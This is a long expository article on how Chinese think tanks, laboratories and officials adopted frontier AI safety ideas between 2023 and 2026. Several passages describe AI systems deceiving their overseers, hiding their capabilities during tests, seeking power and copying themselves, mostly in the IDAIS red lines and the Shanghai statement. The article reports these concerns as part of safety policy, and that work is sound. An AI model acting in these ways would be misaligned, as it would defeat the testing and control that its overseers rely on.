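# How Chinese policy research bodies took up frontier AI safety, 2023 to 2026

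## The frontier safety agenda and the Chinese bodies that do policy research

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from them. People might misuse these models to attack computer networks or to make biological and chemical weapons. They might also lose control of a model and be unable to direct, correct or stop it. Researchers in Britain and North America developed most of the policy ideas in this field. From 2023 onwards, Chinese laboratories, university institutes and ministry think tanks took up many of them and adapted them to China's political priorities and vocabulary.

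### The agenda as it stood in 2023

Much of the agenda depends on testing. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) argued that developers need two kinds of evaluation, or structured test. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what harm a model could do, such as mounting a cyberattack or manipulating people. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to use such abilities for harm. The paper argued that the results should guide decisions about training, releasing and securing models.

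A frontier safety policy, or risk framework, is a developer's advance commitment to safety measures that take effect once a model crosses a specified threshold of dangerous capability. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), the developer announces which capabilities it will test for, what result counts as crossing a threshold and what protections will follow, and then repeats the tests at set intervals. The first such policy appeared in September 2023.

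A red line is a capability, behaviour or level of risk that those who set it declare intolerable. Crossing one should halt development or release, whereas crossing an ordinary threshold brings extra safeguards. A yellow line is an early-warning threshold set below a red one. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a recommended set of red lines in Beijing through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of senior researchers. The Carnegie Endowment analyst Sheehan (2024) describes the agreement in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*.

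An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies the risks of advanced AI or tests for them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park AI summit in England. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) sums up the work of these early institutes as technical research (above all safety testing), standard-setting, and cooperation at home and abroad.

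Emergency preparedness means reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe before one starts. Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The idea fit China's Emergency Response Law, which already divides the handling of any disaster into four phases. Officials first try to prevent the disaster and prepare for it, then watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings, then rescue people and contain the damage, and finally rebuild. Zhang and colleagues propose that capability tests and thresholds could form part of the first two phases.

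Chinese scholars helped write some of this agenda. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) had four co-authors at Chinese universities: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Gao Qiqi of East China University of Political Science and Law. Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xue is one of China's most influential scholars of technology policy. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The agenda therefore had advocates in China whom officials already knew.

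### Who does the research, and who stands behind it

Most of the Chinese bodies that work on frontier risk answer to the party-state, though to different parts of it. The table draws mainly on work by Elmgren and Guest and on *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

| Body | Main work | Tie to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Builds and tests large models; hosts a leading annual AI conference | Money from the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology |
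| Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI research, safety benchmarks, some policy papers | Money from the Shanghai city government |
| Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) | Policy research, international forums | Part of Tsinghua University; its head, Xue Lan, advises the State Council, China's cabinet |
| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Security research, unofficial dialogues with American experts | Part of Tsinghua University; its head, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs |
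| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Technology policy research, third-party testing of AI | Think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Industrial research, support for industry associations | Also under MIIT |
| TC260 | National cybersecurity standards, including standards for AI | Committee of the national standards body; works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of AI services |
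| Concordia AI | Safety research, testing, contacts between Chinese and foreign experts | Social enterprise that often works with state-backed partners |

The two laboratories primarily build AI. The state funds Shanghai AI Laboratory mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs, and Elmgren and Guest note that safety is not its stated focus. But the laboratory also measures the industry's risks, and by mid-2024 Sheehan counted it among the country's most prolific producers of technical safety research. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute also has a convening role. With I-AIIG, it hosted the Paris event in February 2025 that launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that serves as China's counterpart to the safety institutes.

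Singer and colleagues explain that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. I-AIIG and CISS share many staff, but I-AIIG concentrates on AI policy while CISS covers international security more broadly. By July 2024, CISS had held ten rounds of talks on AI and security with American experts.

CAICT influences companies more directly. It has tested AI products since 2018 and runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include private developers. It recently began adding frontier risks to its safety tests, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. CCID is a more unusual participant in this field. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and has done little work on AI itself.

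These bodies work together on setting standards. In 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Safety in China lists one vice-chair each from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for evaluating information security. Researchers who design safety tests therefore draft the group's standards together with security officials.

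Concordia AI, based in Beijing, is not part of a ministry or university, but it contributes to policy largely through bodies that are. In March 2024 it joined CAICT in collecting examples of good practice in managing frontier risks. It is also the main English-language source on AI safety in China, and it has a stake in the progress it reports.

Foreign experts also take part in this research. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had co-leads from Renmin University in Beijing, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge. Its contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a centre of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

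### From an expert's paper to a rule

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes Chinese rule-making on AI as a funnel with four layers. The first is a change in the world, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. In the second, party ideology and the priorities of Xi Jinping, the party's leader, determine whether the change counts as a problem and which solutions are unacceptable. In the third, scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies debate solutions, and in the fourth, party and state agencies turn some of their proposals into rules. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers.

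A frontier safety idea usually starts in an expert paper, passes through internal advice and conference speeches into a party document, and may end in a technical standard or a binding rule. The principle that people must keep control of AI has travelled most of that way:

- In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a large state-funded laboratory in Shenzhen, co-wrote a paper on how an AI system that outgrew human abilities would end in catastrophe unless people took countermeasures.
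- In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, with Xue Lan in the chair, published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times.
- In June 2023 BAAI gave a full day of its conference to frontier safety.
- In October 2023 Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the committee's wording almost exactly.
- In September 2025 TC260 placed human control at the head of the principles in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that reached version 3.0 in September 2026.

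The order of events does not prove that the experts caused the later steps, since human control was already a central theme of the international debate. The principle of human control also had not become a detailed legal duty when Zhang and colleagues surveyed Chinese regulation. They found that existing measures dealt mainly with content and ordinary security harms.

Internal advice is the hardest stage to observe. Gao addressed the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, at a 2018 study session on AI, but public reports give few details of the talk. Seats on official committees are easier to trace. They show who has access but not whose advice prevailed.

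The later stages are better documented. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes how TC260 and the computer emergency response centre produced the 2025 framework under CAC guidance, with contributors from laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. TC260 had published a draft plan of standards only four months after the framework's first version. Standards for labelling AI-generated content were among the first to take effect. However, Elmgren and Guest found that TC260's technical guidance of February 2024 encouraged companies to consider deception and self-improvement by AI systems, but that a later draft of the more authoritative national standard omitted those risks.

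For the early binding rules on algorithms and AI, the CAC raised an issue with the party's Central Committee, obtained approval and wrote a draft, often with experts from think tanks attached to other ministries. It then brought in those ministries as co-signatories, which secured their support and helped with enforcement. Outside ideas can still influence the final rules. For example, academics and journalists documented how scheduling algorithms endangered food-delivery workers, and the CAC's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms included protections for them. Public anger helped in that case, but it usually doesn't accompany warnings about future AI systems.

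### Why academics carry the ideas

In the United States, technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy. Sheehan argued in 2024 that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate, and that the government fills its advisory bodies with academics instead. Singer and colleagues call academics "main conduits for policy ideas" because they bring technical knowledge and foreign contacts to leaders who need both. Companies still have some influence. Tencent popularised the neutral term "deep synthesis" for what others called deepfakes, and regulators adopted it.

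AI regulation has also been an unusually open subject because it is new and technical, and ministries have not spent decades defending their positions on it. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) describes Chinese regulators' willingness to adapt foreign ideas, whether from friend or foe, as a real advantage. But few scholars will oppose the party's ideology, and officials will not consider a proposal that contradicts Xi's expressed wishes. Closeness to power therefore limits what an adviser can propose, and foreign safety ideas tend to reach officials in a form that already suits state goals.

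### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both safety and security. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) separates the two for English readers, using safety for harm that AI systems may cause through accident or misuse and security for attacks on the systems themselves. In Chinese policy, anquan also includes national security and political control of information. For example, the safety and values category on BAAI's testing platform covers whether a model produces material that could help a cyberattack and whether it slanders the Communist Party.

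In a 2018 speech, Xi said China must ensure that AI is "anquan, reliable and controllable". Anquan can mean "safe" or "secure". If Xi meant "safe", he was asking for AI systems that do not cause accidents and that people can correct or stop. If he meant "secure", he was asking China to protect its AI from hostile interference and not to depend on foreigners for it, and "controllable" would mean Chinese control of the technology rather than human control of a machine. Sheehan concluded from the context that party leaders had long meant national security and sovereign control. Early uses of the phrase are therefore poor evidence that they feared runaway AI.

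Analysts disagree about how much the meaning has changed since. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines a national standard for generative AI services that lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed an industry safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to that standard, and China Media Project infers that the pledge, too, puts political security first. Sheehan, by contrast, points out that when party leaders called for oversight of AI anquan in July 2024, they put the clause alongside threats to public safety, such as disasters and unsafe food and drugs, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section.

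These findings are compatible because the same institutions use the word in both senses. The standard is strong evidence of what regulators check before a model reaches the public, but weaker evidence of what the companies meant by their pledge. When the context doesn't make the meaning clear, some translators write "safety/security", as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* does for the name of CAICT's tests.

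### Equal weight for development and security

Chinese policy documents on AI often call for equal emphasis on anquan and development. In April 2023, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard that Sheehan thought chatbots might never meet. Scholars, companies and officials debated the draft in public. The final version in July was much less restrictive and included the call for equal emphasis. Singer and colleagues connect the change to the party's wish to revive economic growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

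Because anquan is a broad term, both halves of the formula can support faster development, although an English reader may read the formula as a balance between speed and caution. Chinese policy advisers often quote a party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and on that view falling behind the United States in AI is itself a failure of anquan.

CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be meant to stress safety abroad while keeping development as the main concern at home. They similarly suggest that CCID, a body devoted to industrial growth, may be in the network to balance the members who worry about risk. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China still gave development more weight than risk, in rhetoric and in practice, although the growing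 technical detail of its safety standards suggested that the concern with risk was becoming more than symbolic.

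## From AI ethics principles to catastrophic risk, 2019 to 2023

Chinese experts first raised the loss of human control over AI in documents that were mostly about ethics. In 2019 Chinese research on AI governance dealt mainly with privacy, fairness, jobs and weapons. A set of principles might include a sentence on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. By November 2023 the Chinese government had signed an international declaration on catastrophic harm from frontier models.

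### Four early texts on human control

BAAI released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019, and Tsinghua University, Peking University and several national research institutes endorsed them the same day. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting. Most of the fifteen points concern matters such as privacy, informed consent and employment. Under the heading of long-term planning, however, the *Principles* encourage research on the risks of superintelligence and of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all intellectual work. They also call for organisations and regions to cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race".

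Three weeks later an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight national principles. Zeng was a main drafter of this text too, as CISS (2019) noted in its account of a forum that July. Both texts end with a call for research on future risks and a wish that AI should always benefit society. The committee wrote only of "increasingly advanced AI", whereas the Beijing drafters had named AGI and superintelligence. The fifth national principle is that AI should be "secure/safe and controllable", in the translation by DigiChina (2019), a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. The translation gives both "secure" and "safe" because the Chinese word anquan can mean either.

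Fu Ying, the former vice minister who heads CISS, led work on a third set of principles in 2019. According to Singer and colleagues, these also included the idea that AI should be safe or secure and controllable. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance used the same phrase in a draft pledge released on 31 May, and the New America translation (2019) introduced the pledge as "relatively general". As in Xi's 2018 speech, "controllable" need not refer to runaway AI. Fu thought that danger was distant, and in December 2019 she called very intelligent AI "still a far reach for mankind" in *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (Fu, 2019).

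The Ethical Norms that the science ministry's committee published in September 2021 have the firmest wording of the four: "Ensure that AI is always under human control", as translated in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has "meaningful human control", a phrase familiar from the debate on autonomous weapons. In both versions the sentence follows a list of rights: people may refuse a service that uses AI, stop dealing with an AI system, or shut one down at any time. These rights would protect the customer of a bank or a delivery app as much as they would guard against a system that resisted its operators, so the norms are weaker evidence of concern about runaway AI than the sentence on human control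 suggests.

| Text | Control | More advanced AI | Looking for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Improve "robustness, reliability, and controllability" | Encourage research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence | Make systems easier to trace and audit |
| National governance principles, June 2019 | "Secure/safe and controllable" | Anticipate risks from "increasingly advanced AI" | Build the ability to assess AI security |
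| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | AI "always under human control" | No separate provision | Monitor and evaluate risks, give early warning, prepare for emergencies |

The 2021 norms come closest to the later frontier safety agenda, since under them managers should set up early warnings and suppliers should plan for emergencies. But the committee did not name any dangerous capabilities to test for or any test results that should stop a project. It asked developers for self-discipline, better data, less bias, and systems that would "gradually" become open to audit. CSET pointed out that the committee had not specified any enforcement or punishments. A developer could decide for itself whether its system was controllable enough. No Western company had a frontier safety policy in 2021 either.

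Chinese officials and researchers knew that principles alone would change little. Fu wrote that the government planned to set up twenty pilot zones by 2023 to test the national principles, and would also measure research projects against them. In *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, Chinese researchers argued that such principles also needed technical methods for building ethical limits into models and products.

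### Why regulators dealt with content first

When Chinese regulators moved from principles to binding rules, they focused mostly on content security, or control over what AI systems show or tell the public. They regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and required conspicuous labels on synthetic media in 2022. The 2023 generative AI measures required providers to carry out security assessments, which dealt mainly with politically sensitive output. Singer and colleagues judge that policymakers saw risks in powerful future systems, but that their immediate priority was to protect the party's tightly managed information environment.

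This order also had practical reasons. Recommendation feeds and deepfakes already reached hundreds of millions of people and fell within the CAC's existing work on the internet. An official can check whether a video has a label or whether a chatbot answers a forbidden question, but in 2021 there was no comparable check for loss of control.

Policy researchers also gave regulators little reason to hurry. At the July 2019 forum, which Fu chaired, Sun Maosong of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence listed things AI could not do and warned against making policies and norms too early. In *Advances in AI Technology and Evolution of the International System*, the international relations scholar Feng Shuai wrote that deep learning was very unlikely to lead to general AI. Feng cited an American government council's estimate that general AI was several decades away, and described what AI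 would be like at the stage of superintelligence as "mostly imaginary and hypothetical". The article therefore concentrates on unemployment, inequality and war in an age of narrow AI, which can do only particular tasks.

Security scholars worried more about weapons. ChatGPT was already famous by the spring of 2023, but CISS, a leading Tsinghua centre, could still treat AI security as chiefly a military subject. Its review of global AI security governance, *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (Zhu and Su, 2023), mentioned the excitement over the chatbot, including talk of its military uses, and then turned to autonomous weapons and a recent Dutch summit on military AI.

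### The turn of 2023

Feng's view changed within the year. In October 2023 Feng and colleagues at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a foreign policy think tank, wrote that large language models seemed to have brought humanity to the threshold of general AI. They wanted international rules to keep technical progress in line with human values. Progress in the models had made the earlier estimate that general AI was several decades away outdated, and that estimate had been the main argument for leaving the subject to philosophers.

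By then some Chinese scientists had taken a public position on extinction risk from AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included leading Chinese academics and industry figures, according to Singer and colleagues. Zeng was one of them. He had also signed an open letter in March that called for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that itself campaigns on extinction risk.

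A signature takes little effort and commits only the person who signs. Zeng's is more significant than most because he had helped write the national principles and sat on the committee that issued them. His warning about extinction in 2023 was also consistent with his earlier views, as he had called for research on superintelligence in 2019.

In July 2023 the United Nations Security Council held its first open meeting on AI. The UN secretary-general, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Zeng briefed it (China Daily, 2023). China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, proposed five principles for governing AI. MIRI, in a later edition of its collection, quotes Zhang's wish to stop the technology from becoming "a runaway wild horse". Zhang asked countries to make sure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", and linked this to the older worry about weapons by asking in the same sentence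 that machines not kill autonomously.

In November, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Britain had made severe risks from the most capable models the main subject of its AI summit, and had invited China despite strong objections. About two weeks before the summit, China had announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, and several prominent Chinese scientists had joined Western colleagues in a statement at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety.

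Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, spoke for China at the opening session. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that he called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have a stronger voice. The first point repeats the norm that his ministry's committee had published in 2021. By signing the declaration, the Chinese government formally recognized the idea of catastrophic risk from frontier models, which none of the earlier Chinese texts had mentioned. But the declaration was a political statement and imposed no tests on Chinese developers. The CAC could have imposed such tests but continued to concentrate on content.

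### Early technical research

Chinese laboratories and universities had meanwhile begun to study these risks experimentally. Much of the work concerned alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Singer and colleagues point to comprehensive surveys of alignment methods, one led from Peking University, as a sign of how sophisticated Chinese research had become. Yang Yaodong, also at Peking University, worked on ways for a weaker model to correct a stronger one. This matters because people may one day need to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

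Other groups wrote tests for dangerous behaviour. By the spring of 2024, Shanghai AI Laboratory had published SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark with more than 200 questions in categories such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks, malware and psychological manipulation. Such questions can test whether a model gives a dangerous answer, but not whether the answer would help an attacker succeed, which a dangerous-capability evaluation needs to establish. Researchers at Tianjin University included power-seeking and self-awareness in a benchmark called OpenEval. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark combined ordinary tests of harmlessness with tests for Chinese values such as harmony, which made frontier risks and cultural fit part of the same research programme.

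In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted an average of six frontier safety papers a month from April to October 2023, and nearly fifteen a month over the following half-year. Alignment was the most common subject, and few papers were about how frontier models work internally. Concordia AI's list of key research groups shrank from thirteen to eleven over the same period, but only because it had tightened its criteria to require a senior researcher who had guided at least three frontier safety papers in about a year. Most of the groups were in universities, and most were in Beijing or Shanghai.

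These figures show more activity, but they are a rough guide to how worried the researchers were. Concordia AI counted only papers on large models or on AI for scientific research, so the total would have risen anyway as Chinese computer scientists moved to large models. It also counted work on watermarks and deepfake detection, which regulators wanted for content security. The new interest had not spread far beyond the laboratories. The same report found that influential industry associations had set up safety projects and committees, but these still dealt mainly with content and data.

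### Foreign ideas and older Chinese worries

One explanation for the turn to catastrophic risk is that some Chinese scholars had worried about it for years before they found an audience. Singer and colleagues trace this concern among Chinese technical experts to at least the late 2010s, and say it reached policy significantly in 2021. Another explanation is that Chinese experts adopted the concern from abroad, since the extinction statement came from San Francisco and the Bletchley agenda from London.

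The older texts support them and suggest a somewhat earlier date for policy. Around mid-2018 the translator Jeffrey Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter #14* presented an essay by Zhao Tingyang, a well-known philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhao treated superintelligence as a threat to human existence. He proposed that engineers build in a mechanism to destroy any AI system that tried to rewrite its own program, and that people secure boundless energy so they would not have to compete with machines for it. He also thought the problem needed a new world politics based on the classical Chinese idea of tianxia, "all under heaven". A year later the Beijing AI Principles included Zeng's concern about superintelligence, and the national principles included a weaker form of it. Chinese scholars had published this concern before 2023, so it was not imported that year.

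But the early concern also had foreign sources. An early white paper on AI security by a major Chinese think tank, translated by DigiChina, cited Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the Asilomar Principles, which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had helped to launch in 2017. The speakers at Fu's forum in July 2019 included Americans from RAND and the Center for a New American Security. Fu and Allen (2020) recall in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that Chinese and American experts began a series of unofficial talks on military AI in October 2019.

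The order of publication doesn't show who influenced whom. According to the timeline in TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), the head of the Chinese search company Baidu spoke about the company's AI principles in May 2018, twelve days before Google published its own. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI only three days before BAAI released the Beijing text. Three days is too short for copying, so both groups of drafters more likely drew on the same international discussion. Zeng wanted to take part in that discussion. He described the Beijing principles as an invitation to dialogue in Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), and told Fu's forum that China should share its own philosophy with the world.

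Earlier Chinese concern about AI explains who was ready to speak in 2023, but not why so many others listened. Between 2019 and 2021, references to superintelligence in the ministry's texts became vaguer and then disappeared, which suggests that the concern was not gaining ground on its own. Foreign organisers then gave Zeng and others a statement to sign and the government a summit to attend, and supplied the specific language of frontier models and catastrophic harm.

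The arrival of large language models accounts for the research papers better than either explanation does. The average number of papers per month rose at about the time of the Bletchley summit, but a paper usually takes months to write, so the summit can't have prompted the first of them. Many of the experiments had also only just become possible. For example, researchers from Tsinghua and the Chinese company RealAI tested whether manipulated images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, neither of which was available to the public before 2023.

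## How bridging organisations carry ideas in both directions

A bridging organisation carries research and policy ideas between Chinese and foreign experts. Its staff choose foreign work, translate it and restate it in terms that Chinese officials use. They may also hold forums, write documents with state-backed partners and report Chinese developments to readers abroad. Concordia AI does all of this from Beijing, and other people and institutions do parts of it.

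### Concordia AI

Brian Tse, the founder and head of Concordia AI, had worked with both Chinese and Western institutions before setting it up. In *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Tse describes starting out at Tsinghua University and a hardware start-up, then joining the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group founded at Oxford. Around 2019 Tse advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Back in Beijing, Tse worked with BAAI on an early set of Chinese AI ethics principles and founded Concordia AI at about that time.

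Tse calls Concordia AI an "independent social enterprise", which describes a purpose rather than a type of legal entity. The Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a startup. Neither that profile nor the ones by GovAI and SCAI (2025), a Singapore conference on AI, names a funder, so readers can't tell from them whether Concordia AI depends more on foreign donors, Chinese partners or paying clients, each of whom might want it to tell a different story.

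Concordia AI's ties to Chinese institutions are easier to see. GovAI lists Tse as a governance adviser to the World AI Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai, and as an expert member of the safety committee of CAICT's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Tse is also an AI expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. Concordia AI's staff take part in national standards committees, advise government bodies and help laboratories write safety policies. In 2025, for example, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. This work gives Concordia AI unusual access, some of which it would probably lose if it criticised its partners harshly.

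### What its annual reports tell foreign readers

Concordia AI has published four editions of *The State of AI Safety in China*, in October 2023, May 2024, July 2025 and July 2026. The first appeared just before the Bletchley summit, where Tse shared it with other guests. Staff later presented it to more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

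The reports use foreign categories to organise Chinese material. For the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI adopted the scope of the British summit, which covered the most capable general-purpose models and narrower systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. It sorted Chinese research papers with a scheme based on the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher. It left out autonomous weapons and most of AI security, including the protection of a model's trained parameters from theft.

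These choices let a foreign reader compare Chinese research directly with Western research. But anquan is broader than frontier risk, so the reports cover only part of what a Chinese official means by the word. Translations can show how a Chinese institution orders its own concerns. Ding's *ChinAI #343*, for example, presents the main points of CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety and security governance.

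### Forums at the World AI Conference

Concordia AI brings foreign experts to a Chinese audience at WAIC, where its forum on 5 July 2024 had sessions on safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation (Concordia AI, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, presented the findings of an international scientific report on AI safety and called for risk thresholds and early warnings. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened the day and in one speech referred to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, the Bletchley Declaration and Shanghai's policy for promoting its AI industry. A local official could present a foreign safety agenda as part of work that Beijing and Shanghai had already approved.

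Some Chinese speakers had their own terms for the problem. Zhou Bowen and a colleague from Shanghai AI Laboratory explained the "45-degree law", under which a model's safety should improve about as fast as its capabilities, which would trace a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. The idea is close to the official call for equal emphasis on development and security, which makes it easier for officials to accept than a proposal to stop. But the law sets no point at which a developer must halt, and Zhou also suggested yellow and red lines at that year's conference.

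The legal scholar Zhang Linghan was more sceptical of the imported approach. Zhang pointed out the limits of governing AI by level of risk and said that China was pursuing a strategy based on values instead. Zhang thought Chinese law had to help a "leading follower" develop the technology while setting reasonable legal responsibilities.

The forum is now held every year, but it is one of many. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at WAIC in 2025, out of more than a hundred in total. There were 15 the year before, so interest has been steady rather than growing rapidly. At the 2026 forum, according to AI Safety in China, Bengio, Zhou, Xue Lan and others discussed open-weight models and self-improving AI systems.

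### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The red lines discussed at these forums came largely from another channel, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023: Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, ran the meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum now supports the series, which, according to its own site, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

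At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed five red lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wrote that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
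- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross any of the other lines.

The other four lines depend on the last, because a model that hid its abilities during a test would pass it. Testers cannot apply the list until someone decides how much help with a weapon is "substantial" and how much power is "undue". The signatories knew this and called for methods to make the lines measurable before any model came close to crossing them. They also wanted developers to be responsible for showing, through tests or mathematical proofs, that a model would not cross a line.

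For enforcement, the scientists asked governments to register AI models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. They also proposed that countries lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. China already had a register, and *The State of AI Safety in China* counted at least 117 generative AI products on it by the spring of 2024. But companies had to register because they offered a service to the public, while the scientists wanted registration to depend on how powerful a model was, even if the public could not use it.

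The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025 with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory as partners, focused mainly on deception. Earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some current systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate the checking, and systems designed to be safe from the start. The Shanghai statement put more emphasis on verification than the Beijing statement, which had listed what AI must not do.

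Gu (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report for the news site Huanqiu, put the Beijing red lines in local terms by comparing them to the *jinguzhou* (紧箍咒). In the novel *Journey to the West*, this is the spell that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head whenever he misbehaves. Yao also made a more practical argument, which may appeal even to local officials who care little about runaway AI. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* quotes his view that Shanghai could attract experts from overseas and become one of the world's most important centres for governing AI safety.

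Several Chinese signatories hold posts from which they can reach officials:

| Signatory | Statements signed include | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | 2023, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai, London | Heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a founding member of CnAISDA |
| Xue Lan | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Advises the State Council; chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI |
| Fu Ying | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Former vice minister of foreign affairs; heads CISS |
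| Zeng Yi | 2023, Beijing, Venice | Sat on the science ministry's committee and on the UN's advisory body on AI |
| Huang Tiejun | Beijing | Chairman of BAAI |

People from the Chinese AI companies Zhipu, ByteDance and RealAI also signed in Beijing. The day after the discussions there, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from FAR.AI, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". That is the organisers' impression, and expressing enthusiasm in a private meeting did not commit the officials to anything.

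Premier Li Qiang had already spoken of red lines that AI must not cross at Davos in January 2024, before the Beijing meeting. The Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing added a specific list. About two months later, in May 2024, Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited to the AI summit in Seoul. Concordia AI records that Tse told a ministers' session there about the five red lines and about safety tests under way at Chinese institutions.

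One of the proposals became less demanding as it entered Chinese debate. In March 2024 Ya-Qin Zhang signed the Beijing statement, which repeats the call to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety. At Concordia AI's forum in July, he suggested 10 per cent, while another speaker, the law professor Ji Weidong, still supported a third. Neither figure was binding, but Zhang may have thought Chinese companies were more likely to accept the lower one.

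### One phrase in two versions

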